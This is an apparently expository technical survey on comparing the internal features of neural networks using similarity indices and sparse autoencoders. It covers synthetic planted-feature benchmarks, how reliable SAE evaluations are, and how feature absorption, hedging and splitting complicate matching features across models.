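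The indices are more informative about shared features when both models use almost the same code, as a model and its fine-tuned copy may. If the shared features keep exactly the same random directions, their overlaps no longer cancel. Under the assumptions used for partial overlap, the expected CKA becomes u × (m + ul + 1) / (m + l + 1). Two models that share all their features then score 1 at any width. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, sharing half of them gives about 0.27, compared with 0.05 for independent codes.

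Jiralerspong and Bricken used a pair of models with 1,946 shared features and 51 exclusive to each model, in 256 dimensions. For a pair of this size, CKA would be about 0.95 if the shared directions were identical and all features were equally variable. It would also be about 0.95 if the models shared all 1,997 features and each direction in the second model were rotated independently by about 13°. CKA alone therefore can't distinguish a model that has lost 51 features and gained 51 others from one that has kept them all but shifted their directions slightly.

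## Recovering the features first and then comparing them

The indices depend on how each model packs its features into neurons. The proposed remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder on each model to undo the packing, then compare the autoencoders' latents instead of the models' neurons. If both autoencoders recovered the planted features exactly, models with the same features would have the same latents, apart from order and scale, even if their feature directions differed.

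Most planted tests use a TopK autoencoder. Its encoder calculates the latents by multiplying the activations by a matrix, adding a bias, keeping the k largest results and setting the rest to zero.

### When recovery is possible

Recovery is impossible if two different lists of feature values produce the same activations. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the spark condition, which rules this out for lists with at most k active features. Random directions almost always satisfy it if the model has at least 2k dimensions. But the condition guarantees only that the right list is unique. Finding it could require trying every combination of k features, and a little noise could lead to the wrong list.

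The compressed-sensing rule usually requires more dimensions, roughly k ln(n/k) for n features with k active at once, but practical algorithms can then recover the feature values and tolerate some noise. The feature directions must also approximately preserve the distances between sparse lists of values, which random directions do with high probability. For 1,024 features, the rule gives about 111 dimensions if 32 are active and about 177 if 64 are. Liu and colleagues note that the true threshold may differ from this by a constant factor, so a width just above it may not be enough.

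### Why a guarantee is not a working decoder

Compressed sensing assumes that the feature directions are known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations alone.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for this case, which shows that if two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, they must be identical apart from order and scale. The theorem relies on a special set of data points, whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 points, about 19 times as many as Song and colleagues used in their own experiment. For 1,024 features with 32 active, no dataset could be large enough. Training may well succeed with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, or that training will reach a perfect reconstruction.

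Even with the right directions, a standard encoder can't always find the right values, as in the earlier example of three features at 120° in a plane. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors. If at most two features are active and their values are positive, the activations lie in the sector between the active features. A decoder that first identified the sector could calculate both values exactly.

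A standard encoder instead takes one fixed weighted sum of the activations for each latent. To read feature 1 correctly, this sum has to be 1 for the first arrow alone and stay at 1 when the second or third arrow is added, so it must be 0 for the second and third arrows. But the three arrows add up to zero, so the sum for the first arrow would have to be 0 as well. No weights meet all these requirements, and a bias doesn't help because it would shift the reading by the same amount at every strength.

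O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that an encoder made of one linear step and one simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse list of values when there are fewer dimensions than features and at least two features can be active at once. They call the encoder's shortfall from the best possible sparse code the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

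The theorem doesn't establish the size of the gap, which may be small on a particular kind of data. In experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues compared a standard encoder with a deeper network and with methods that search for the best values separately for each input. They report that the more sophisticated methods inferred the values considerably better with little extra computation.

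### Models with identical features

Liu and colleagues tested recovering the features before comparing them on pairs of models that share all 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. They began with the trained pairs described earlier, whose second layer learned from the true feature values, and used linear regression to predict model B's activations from the features recovered from model A. R² stayed near 1 as long as the models had at least as many dimensions as the rule requires, even though the fit between raw activations fell with compression.

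They then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations alone, as one would have to with a real model. The scores were well above those for raw activations and, at large enough widths, close to those of the networks trained with the true values. Identical models can therefore look similar again once their features have been separated.

The conditions were favourable, however. Each autoencoder had exactly as many latents as there were features and kept the right number active. As in the simulations with random codes, the features were also almost purely on or off. The encoder had to identify which features were active but hardly had to estimate their strengths, so this test provides little evidence about the amortisation gap.

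A more serious limitation is that the two models always had the same features, so a score that was high for every pair would have passed. If recovery were perfect and all features were independent and equally variable, A's latents would explain a share of B's variance equal to the share of B's features that A also has. The two pairs that CKA ranked in the wrong order earlier would then score 1 and 0.5, which is the correct order. But these scores are calculated from those assumptions. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the reversal on raw activations and didn't test whether latents correct it.

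### Controlling for the number of predictors

Liu and colleagues used 1,024 predictors when they predicted B's activations from A's latents, and about 111 when they predicted them from A's neurons at the narrowest width sufficient for 32 active features. Extra predictors can raise R² even if they are unrelated to the planted features.

The overfitting mentioned earlier is one way this happens. On the 8,192 training inputs, 1,024 unrelated predictors would explain about 12.5% of the variance by chance, and 111 would explain about 1.4%. Scoring on new inputs removes this advantage, which is also too small to account for an R² near 1.

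The latents help because the encoder's last step is nonlinear. Linear combinations of A's neurons would add nothing, however many there were, because the regression can already form them. But a random matrix followed by the same nonlinear step would also give the regression 1,024 new functions of the activations, and some of them might help to predict B. A control with an untrained autoencoder would show how much of the gain comes from such functions, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

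The scores with and without access to the true values also may not be fully comparable. Liu and colleagues describe the score for the ordinary autoencoders as a regression between the two sets of latents, whereas the other score uses B's raw activations as its target. They attribute the difference between the scores to having to learn without the true values, but it could come partly from the change of target.

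### Models that share only some features

Longon and colleagues included the untrained baseline. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 64 latents on each of their small networks and compared the latents by soft matching.

With 16 and 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons did. With 32 neurons, where both networks store nearly all 64 features, the latents' score came close to 1. Longon and colleagues suggest that reconstruction errors and the encoder's limits kept it from reaching 1.

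With 8 neurons, the score fell when they replaced neurons with latents. They suspect it fell because the two networks had few features in common. If so, the low score is correct and the higher score for the neurons was misleading. Too much compression is another possible cause. On average, 6.4 of the 64 features are active, so a network that stored all 64 would need about 15 dimensions under the compressed-sensing rule. Sixteen neurons are barely enough for that, and 8 are too few. But the smallest networks drop many features, so they need fewer dimensions for the rest. In all the networks, the latents correlated better with the planted values than the neurons did, although the advantage was smallest with 8 neurons.

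The choice of target made a large difference in Longon and colleagues' regressions. Latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But latents predicted the other network's latents less well than neurons predicted neurons, except with 32 neurons. A regression can mix recovered features back into any code, so only the predicting model needs a good dictionary when the target is raw activations. When the target is also a set of latents, every error in the second dictionary lowers the score. Listing the features that two models share requires both dictionaries to be good, and a regression onto raw activations tests only one.

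### Scoring recovery against the truth

The simplest score pairs each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction, or each feature with its closest latent, and averages the similarities. The two versions can give different results. Suppose there are two features at right angles and two latents, both pointing along feature 1. The average over latents is 1 because both latents match feature 1 perfectly, but the average over features is 0.5 because no latent matches feature 2. Reporting only the average over latents would hide the missing feature.

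One-to-one assignment allows each latent and each feature to be used only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, and the average over the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient:

MCC = Σ |cos(latent, feature)| / min(L, N),

where L is the number of latents, N is the number of features and the sum covers the matched pairs. In the example it is 0.5.

Because MCC divides by the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could score 1 against 16,384 features while missing three-quarters of them. MCC also uses absolute values, so a latent that points in the opposite direction to a feature counts as a match. This makes sense if feature values can be negative, but a latent whose value is never negative can't represent a positive feature by pointing the opposite way.

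O'Neill and colleagues score a latent's direction and its activity separately, because the direction doesn't show whether the latent is active on the right inputs. A common score for activity is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent is active on those and on 100 others, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, even if the latent's direction is perfect.

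When two models have unrelated coordinates, a researcher can match their latents only by their activity. A dictionary with a high MCC and a low F1 would therefore do badly here, even though it had found the right directions.

### SynthSAEBench: recovery under harder conditions

In most of these tests, the features are few and independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) provides a larger generator, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most frequent feature is active on roughly 40% of data points and the rarest on about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active at once.

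Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Weak random correlations connect features across the whole set. This generator makes a new correlated draw for every data point, unlike the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

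Recovering 34 active features out of 16,384 takes about 210 dimensions by the compressed-sensing rule. The model has more than three times as many, so compression alone shouldn't prevent recovery if the directions are known.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million data points. They used fewer latents than features because they expect the same in language models. None recovered the features perfectly, and the designs that reconstructed the activations best did not recover the features best.

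Matching pursuit autoencoders, which have no encoder matrix, achieved the best reconstruction but had poor MCC and F1 scores. They repeatedly choose the latent that best fits what remains of the activations and subtract its contribution. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 scores despite reconstructing poorly. They train nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 128 latents, to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages the early latents to represent general features.

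To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width of the model between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. As the features became more crowded, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. When many directions overlap, a flexible search can probably reconstruct the input well from the wrong latents. O'Neill and colleagues had found that flexible encoders did better, but their data had only 16 independent features. A better search helps if the dictionary is right, but it can also let a wrong dictionary reconstruct the input well enough that training doesn't correct it.

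The autoencoders' best average F1 was about 0.88, while linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, though the two averages don't cover exactly the same features. Each classifier works much like a single latent's encoder, taking a weighted sum of the activations and applying a threshold. An encoder of this form could therefore detect most features accurately, and the autoencoders fell short mainly because training didn't find the right weights.

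The two recovery scores can also move in opposite directions. When features varied more in strength, MCC rose because strong activity made the directions easier to learn, but F1 fell because weak activity became hard to distinguish from interference. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision.

### Checking common benchmarks against planted features

Comparing two real models this way requires choosing an autoencoder without knowing the true features, so researchers often rely on SAEBench, a collection of indirect quality tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check three of those tests.

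He built versions of the tests for planted features and ran them on 35 autoencoders, five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He also included deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most frequent features. A good test should rank the autoencoders in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does.

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect whether a feature, or a combination of features, is active.
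- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most important to a classifier for one feature and checks whether classifiers for its siblings still work.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two features always occur together, deletes the latents tied to the unwanted feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlation of each test with MCC for features among the 4,096 most frequent. The settings are the number of latents the classifier uses in sparse probing and the number the researcher deletes in TPP and SCR.

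| Test | Settings | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. It also passed a negative control, since its scores for features too rare to get their own latents showed no strong positive relationship with MCC. But it can't distinguish good autoencoders from one another. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy, even though their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

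TPP at its usual setting of 10 had no relationship with MCC. SCR looked acceptable at 10 deleted latents but ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with MCC at that setting also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as Chanin varied the properties of the planted features. He recommends against using either test. Sparse probing remains useful for rejecting a bad autoencoder before a comparison, but a high score doesn't mean that most latents correspond to features.

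### Turning the generator into a pair

SynthSAEBench contains one model, but a builder can make a pair as with the simpler generators. The builder draws the feature values for each data point once and multiplies them by two sets of directions, with zeros for the features each model lacks. The hierarchy and correlations then apply to both models.

The hierarchy affects which features can be exclusive. Suppose a parent is exclusive to model A but its children are shared. Whenever one of the children is active in B, the parent must be active in A, so B's activations partly predict a feature that B doesn't have. Making whole trees exclusive avoids this. Each tree has 85 features, so giving each model three trees of its own yields 255 exclusive features per model, 15,874 shared features and an overlap ratio of 0.98. The builder should also remove the random correlations between the exclusive features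 and the rest.

Feature frequency also matters. The roots are the most frequent features, so losing certain trees removes a large part of a model's variance, and a similarity index could detect the change for that reason alone. A dictionary with 4,096 latents will probably have too few to represent most of the rare features. To test whether a method detects exclusivity, the builder should choose exclusive features that the dictionary can recover and report the results separately by frequency.

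Small dictionaries can also make shared features look exclusive to one model. If each of two dictionaries recovered a random 4,096 of the 16,384 features, only about a quarter of the latents in one would have a counterpart in the other, even if the models shared every feature. Both dictionaries will favor frequent features, so the true fraction should be higher. Running the comparison on a pair of models with no exclusive features shows how many latents lack a counterpart because the dictionaries are too small.

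### Agreement between seeds

When the true features are unknown, researchers often retrain an autoencoder from another random start and trust the latents that reappear. Dictionaries trained on language models often fail this check. In models with planted features, researchers can test whether the latents that reappear match the true features.

Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 16 latents from five seeds and calculated MCC between each dictionary and the planted features, and between pairs of dictionaries. The TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 against the planted features, and a standard autoencoder, which uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, scored 0.63. For both designs, agreement between seeds followed recovery of the planted features during training and ended at a similar value. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement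 can serve as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

The result for the standard autoencoder is weaker support than it seems. In a calculation with independent random directions, one-to-one matching between two sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions gives an MCC of about 0.6. The standard autoencoder therefore barely beat chance, and two random dictionaries would agree with each other about as well as with the true features. The experiment shows that agreement and recovery are both high when training succeeds, but not that agreement can distinguish partial success from failure.

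The data may also have disadvantaged the standard autoencoder. The planted values can be negative, but a ReLU latent can't, so representing each feature fully would take two latents, and the autoencoder had only one per feature.

In their test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, Marks and colleagues measured how closely each latent matched a latent from another seed and how closely it matched a planted feature. The two measures had a correlation of 0.625, so agreement between seeds accounts for about 39% of the variation in how well latents match the planted features.

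The exceptions, about 5 or 15 latents per dictionary depending on the run, agreed closely between seeds but matched no planted feature. If this happened between the dictionaries of two different models, a researcher could mistake such latents for shared features. They were active much less often than other latents, so checking how often each latent is active would catch some of them.

Restarting runs in which many latents were inactive raised the correlation to 0.668. Marks and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes two autoencoders to learn similar latents. With both changes, the dictionaries recovered more of the planted features and the misleading group disappeared. But because the penalty pushes the two autoencoders to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that a latent is real. A researcher who uses the penalty on a real model needs another check, such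 as comparing the result with a separately trained autoencoder.

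## Matching concepts that one dictionary splits or absorbs

Pairing latents one to one assumes that both dictionaries divide the features in the same way. This assumption often fails when some features are special cases of others. For example, one dictionary may have a latent for all animals and a latent for dogs, while a second dictionary trained on the same activations may have a latent for dogs and a latent for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the second dictionary's dog latent also represents the general animal feature on inputs about dogs. If a dictionary has latents only for particular kinds of animals and none for animals in general, the animal feature has split.

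When one dictionary splits or absorbs a concept, a matching method can wrongly indicate that the model lacks it. A tree of five planted features is enough to show how this happens.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose "animal" is active on 20% of inputs, always at value 1. Each of those inputs also contains exactly one of four equally common kinds (dog, cat, bird or fish), so each kind is active on 5% of inputs. The five feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activations for a dog are the animal direction plus the dog direction.

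A faithful dictionary has one latent per feature and represents a dog with two latents, each at value 1. An absorbing dictionary uses one merged latent that points halfway between the two directions. If that direction also has length 1, the latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the dog exactly, but the training loss of a standard sparse autoencoder also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of its latent values. That sum is 2 for the faithful dictionary and 1.41 for the absorbing one. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it still benefits from absorption because it can activate only a fixed number of latents, and merging two frees one for another feature.

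Averaged over all inputs, the sum is 0.40 for the faithful dictionary, 0.37 for one that absorbs only dogs and 0.28 for one that merges all four kinds with "animal". The dictionary with the smallest sum for this tree therefore has no animal latent. If the builder lowers the frequency of each kind to 4% of inputs, another 4% contain an animal of none of the planted kinds, and the dictionary still needs a latent for those. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as splitting with an extra category for "none of the other kinds".

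The argument comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption*. Their proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The dog latent's direction becomes dog + δ × animal, and the animal latent's encoder subtracts δ times the dog direction. On a dog, the animal latent has value 1 − δ and the dog latent has value 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the sum of the two values falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases.

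The sum reaches 1 instead of 1.41 because the proof lets the dog latent's direction grow longer without a penalty. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also keeps falling until δ reaches 1, so the conclusion still holds. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries and doesn't show that training always ends at δ = 1.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite failure, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. When k children are active together, each with its own component of length α, coding every child adds kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. Using only the shared direction adds λ plus an error of kα². The shared direction therefore gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), and this formula predicted the change in synthetic data to within 15% in all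 30 settings tested. In the animal tree, only one kind is active at a time, so this collapse never lowers the loss.

### Absorption and hedging in toy experiments

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested the argument with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the frequent one, without changing how often it occurred. The rarer feature's latent absorbed the frequent feature's direction, and the frequent feature's latent stopped responding when both features were present. Recovery of the other two features was unaffected.

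Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. A merged latent has a fixed direction, so it can't adjust the parent's strength separately from the child's. The parent's latent corrected the difference by staying weakly active. Its value was 0.22 when both features had value 1, and it turned off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A milder form of absorption appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

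The researchers also found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. They set this number to 2, although their stated probabilities imply an average of about 2.14 active features. The autoencoder therefore could not always use a separate latent for each active feature, and absorption was one way to reduce the number of latents it needed. A run with a slightly higher limit would show how much of the absorption came from this shortage.

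Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent pointed mainly along the first but also included some of the second, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. When the second feature was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent included a negative amount of it. They call this hedging. It reduces the reconstruction error when there are too few latents for all the features, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove it in either of these cases. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features when they were correlated but not hierarchical.

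Absorption therefore gets worse as dictionaries grow, and hedging gets worse as they shrink. In the animal tree, hedging interferes less with matching than absorption does. A dictionary with one latent for the whole tree would learn the animal direction plus a quarter of each kind's direction. This latent would still match "animal", because it is active on every animal and its calculated cosine with "animal" is 0.89. The cosine falls to about 0.79 if one kind makes up three-quarters of all animals.

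### Matching a faithful dictionary to an absorbing one

Suppose both models contain all five features. Model A's dictionary is faithful, and model B's absorbs some of the kinds. The table gives calculated results for matching the two dictionaries, first by activity and then by direction. Matching by direction assumes that the models share coordinates and uses the cosine threshold of 0.8 from the earlier crosscoder tests.

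| Kinds absorbed in B | Inputs that activate B's animal latent | Its correlation with "animal" | Its F1 | Concepts matched by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| One | 15% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4 of 5 |
| Two | 10% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Three | 5% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2 of 5 |
| Four | no such latent | none | none | 0 of 5 |

The two ways of matching miss different concepts. If B absorbs only dogs, its animal latent still points exactly along "animal", so matching by direction finds "animal" but misses "dog". The merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both the "animal" and "dog" directions, which is too low to match either. Matching by activity finds "dog", because the merged latent is active on exactly the dogs, but the match for "animal" gets worse with each kind of animal that B absorbs. After B absorbs three kinds, its animal latent is active only on fish,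 and its activity is identical to the fish latent's.

The direction results would appear to show one latent exclusive to A, for dogs, and one exclusive to B, for something like dogs. Both findings are false, and a single absorption caused them. An average score can hide the problem, because the mean correlation coefficient for this pair is still 0.94 with one-to-one assignment.

If both dictionaries absorb, the errors can add up. Suppose one has a latent for all animals except dogs and the other has a latent for all animals except cats. Each latent correlates 0.84 with the planted feature, but they correlate only 0.61 with each other. If each dictionary absorbs three kinds and keeps a different one, the two animal latents are never active on the same input. Comparing two dictionaries for the same model, as in the earlier control, would reveal this mismatch. But if both absorb the same kinds,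 the latents match perfectly and the control would miss the absorption.

Partial absorption is easy to miss when F1 is computed by counting any nonzero activation as active. If B's animal latent drops to 0.22 on three of the four kinds, it is still active on every animal and its F1 is 1, but its correlation with the planted feature is 0.74. The test should report both F1 and correlation.

A builder can test a matching method on this tree before training anything, by writing the two dictionaries by hand. If the method fails on these dictionaries, training can't be the cause. The δ construction gives exact control over the amount of absorption. The dog latent's cosine with "dog" is 1/√(1 + δ²), so the match is lost at a threshold of 0.8 once δ exceeds 0.75.

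### Matryoshka autoencoders

One remedy is to prevent the dictionaries from absorbing concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed the Matryoshka autoencoder described earlier for this purpose in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size to each reconstruct the activations on their own, using an objective that adds up all their errors.

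Suppose the smallest dictionary for the animal tree contains only the animal latent. On a dog, this latent can reconstruct the animal direction but not the dog direction, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the latent is inactive on dogs, the error rises to 2. Keeping it inactive would still slightly lower the full dictionary's sparsity loss, but unless the sparsity penalty is large, this doesn't make up for the extra error.

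Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on a planted tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with one latent for each feature. A standard autoencoder absorbed the parent features, so their latents were inactive whenever a child feature was active. The Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly, and its latents overlapped only slightly with the wrong features.

The comparison favoured the Matryoshka autoencoder because, according to the training details, only that version automatically adjusted its sparsity penalty towards the true average of 1.23 active features, a number nobody knows for a real model. The tree also had no more features than dimensions, so the features didn't need to be in superposition. The larger SynthSAEBench trees remove both advantages, and Matryoshka autoencoders still recovered the features best on them, as reported earlier.

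The small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed this with one parent and three children, and found that they could balance hedging against absorption by changing the weight of the inner dictionary's error. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. But they started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that the balanced objective hardly changes a correct dictionary and gives little evidence about whether training would find one. When the children occurred with 2%, 20% and 50% of parents, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, the parent's latent hedged slightly towards the most frequent child and absorbed slightly for the rarest.

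Even with strong hedging, the latents could still be matched to the concepts in the animal tree. If the inner latent learns the animal direction plus a quarter of each kind's direction, the outer latents compensate. The calculated cosine is 0.89 between the inner latent and "animal", and 0.87 between each outer latent and its kind. All five latents pass a threshold of 0.8 and are active on the right inputs. Absorption, by contrast, loses a match even when only one kind is absorbed.

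Two designs also try to prevent absorption during training. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy explicitly, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency between samples. *C²R* claims significantly less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. These claims do not concern matching two dictionaries.

### Matching several latents at once

The other remedies change how to match features that dictionaries divide differently. Each recovers some lost concepts but also produces some false matches. A hard case that the builder needs as a control is a model B that stores the four kinds in directions at right angles and has no animal feature. The earlier advice was to avoid pairs like this, because the kinds in B predict the exclusive parent in A. A faithful dictionary for B has four latents, which are active on exactly the same inputs as the four latents of a dictionary that has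 merged "animal" into every kind.

Many-to-one matching lets a set of latents in B stand for one latent in A. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a suitable definition of splitting, in which a broad latent's active inputs are approximately the union of those of several narrower latents that overlap little. In the animal tree, the union of the four merged latents reproduces "animal" perfectly. The union of the four latents in the kinds-only model does too, so the method finds a match for a feature that model doesn't have. Large sets also allow chance matches, since enough narrow latents can cover almost any group of inputs. Keeping the set small, choosing it on half the inputs and scoring it on the other half reduces chance matches, but not the false match in the kinds-only model.

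Transport matching generalises the soft matching described earlier by letting every latent in A divide its weight among several latents in B, up to a limit for each. If B has merged all four kinds, each kind in A sends its full weight to its counterpart, and "animal" divides its weight equally among the four. With correlation as the similarity, the score is 0.89, the same as for the kinds-only model. Because the method must assign all the weight, it matches even a feature that has no counterpart. Letting it discard weight for a penalty avoids this, but the penalty then acts as a threshold that someone has to choose.

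A third approach compares the subspaces that sets of latents span instead of the individual latents. The animal latent and the merged dog latent span the same plane as separate latents for "animal" and "dog", so absorbing one kind doesn't affect the comparison. If B has merged all four kinds, the animal direction still has a cosine of 0.89 with the nearest direction in the span of the merged latents. For the kinds-only model that cosine is 0, so subspace matching passes the hard case if both models use the same coordinates. For separately trained models, a researcher would first have to fit a linear map between their activations. That map could send each kind in B to "animal" plus the same kind in A, which would produce the false match again.

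Subspace matching also accepts different features that lie in the same plane, as they might if fine-tuning had replaced two features with two others. And any large set of directions matches by chance. In 256 dimensions, the space spanned by 64 random directions has a cosine of about 0.5 with an arbitrary direction, and with 164 random directions the cosine is about 0.8.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They linked a latent in a smaller dictionary to one in a larger dictionary if the cosine between their directions exceeded a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma 2. They then grouped all latents connected by links and swapped whole groups between the dictionaries. They counted unlinked latents in the larger dictionary as new. Adding these to the smaller dictionary usually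 improved its reconstruction, while adding a latent similar to an existing one usually made it worse. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the latents were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

On the animal tree, a threshold of 0.7 is just low enough to link the merged dog latent to both "animal" and "dog". If B had merged all four kinds, all nine latents in the two dictionaries would form one group. This would correctly match the two trees, but not their individual concepts. The links also depend on the features having equal strength. If the kinds were twice as strong as "animal", the merged latents would have a cosine of 0.89 with their kinds but only 0.45 with "animal", so "animal" would no longer be linked to them.

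Grouping produces false matches when links form chains, because an exclusive feature that overlaps strongly with one member joins the whole group and counts as matched. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and a large one has nine for combinations such as "blue square". Each combination would have a calculated cosine of 0.71 with its colour and its shape, so all 15 latents would end up in one group. Low thresholds also need care in small toy models, where the best match by chance can reach 0.4.

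Another way to use several sizes is to train small and large dictionaries on each model and call a concept shared if it matches at any pair of sizes. This could recover "animal" from a small dictionary that hasn't absorbed it. But with four sizes per model there are 16 comparisons, each of which can produce matches by chance. A small dictionary can also merge several features that are often active together into one latent, which could be mistaken for a general feature that the model doesn't store.

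Giving credit for an ancestor is the most lenient remedy. If the best partner for "animal" is a dog latent, the match counts in part, because dogs are animals. The rule requires knowing the tree, which a builder does but someone studying a real model usually doesn't. It credits the kinds-only model with "animal", and would do so even if the model stored only dogs. In SynthSAEBench's four-level trees, one latent for a bottom-level feature could earn credit for three ancestors. A test that uses this rule should report the credit separately from ordinary matches.

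### Separating "absent" from "divided differently"

A method that reports only "matched" or "not matched" has to label a split feature as one or the other. It is better to report three outcomes: matched whole, divided differently, and absent. The last two are hard to tell apart, because many-to-one matching can't distinguish a model whose "animal" feature was split by the dictionary into kinds of animal from a model that stores only the kinds.

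The raw activations contain the missing information, because dogs and fish share a direction in a model with an animal feature but not in the kinds-only model. A linear classifier trained on all four kinds can't reveal this difference, since adding up the four separate directions also detects every animal. But if the researcher trains the classifier on dogs, cats and birds and then tests it on fish, it can detect fish only through a shared direction. By calculation, the shortest weight vector that gives 1 for each of the three training kinds gives 0.75 for fish if the model has an animal feature and 0 if it doesn't.

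This leads to a procedure that doesn't use the planted labels, starting from whichever dictionary has the broader latent:

1. Look for a single partner. If there is one above the threshold, the latent is matched whole.
2. If not, look for a small set of latents in the other dictionary that together are active on the same inputs. Choose the set on half the data and check it on the rest.
3. Leave out the inputs of one latent in the set, train a linear classifier on the other model's activations to detect the broad latent, and test it on the inputs left out. Repeat for each latent in the set.
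4. If the classifier works on the inputs left out, call the feature divided differently. If it doesn't, call it absent.

If step 2 finds no set, the second dictionary may be too small to have latents for the concept. The researcher can still run step 3 by grouping the inputs by the narrower latents in the first dictionary. This procedure is a proposal based on the calculations above. It needs its own test on planted pairs, because overlapping directions and correlated features would make the gap between 0.75 and 0 less clear.

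The builder then compares the answers with the truth:

| What the builder planted | Matched whole | Divided differently | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" in both models | Correct | Correct, but the dictionaries differ | Missed shared feature |
| "Animal" in A only, kinds in both | False match | False match | Correct |
| The whole tree in A only | False match | False match | Correct |

Suppose the pair has 100 shared parent features, and the method matches 60 whole, finds 30 divided differently and reports 10 as absent. It has detected 90% of the shared parents, and a third of those are divided differently. A one-to-one method would have reported 40 as missing, without showing that 30 of those were due to the dictionaries. The false matches in the second and third rows need separate rates, because a method can do well on exclusive trees and still fail every time on an exclusive parent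 with shared kinds.

If the builder trained small networks instead of sampling activations, the list of planted features may not be the right standard. Shi and colleagues point out that a model can merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the model correctly. The builder should check whether the network gave the two features separate directions before counting a merged latent as an error.

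### Tests on planted trees so far

The best-tested remedy is Matryoshka training. Bussmann and colleagues; Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso; and the SynthSAEBench study all tried it on trees of planted features, but each compared a single dictionary with those features. Recovering the features better in each model should make them easier to match across models, though none of these experiments measured that.

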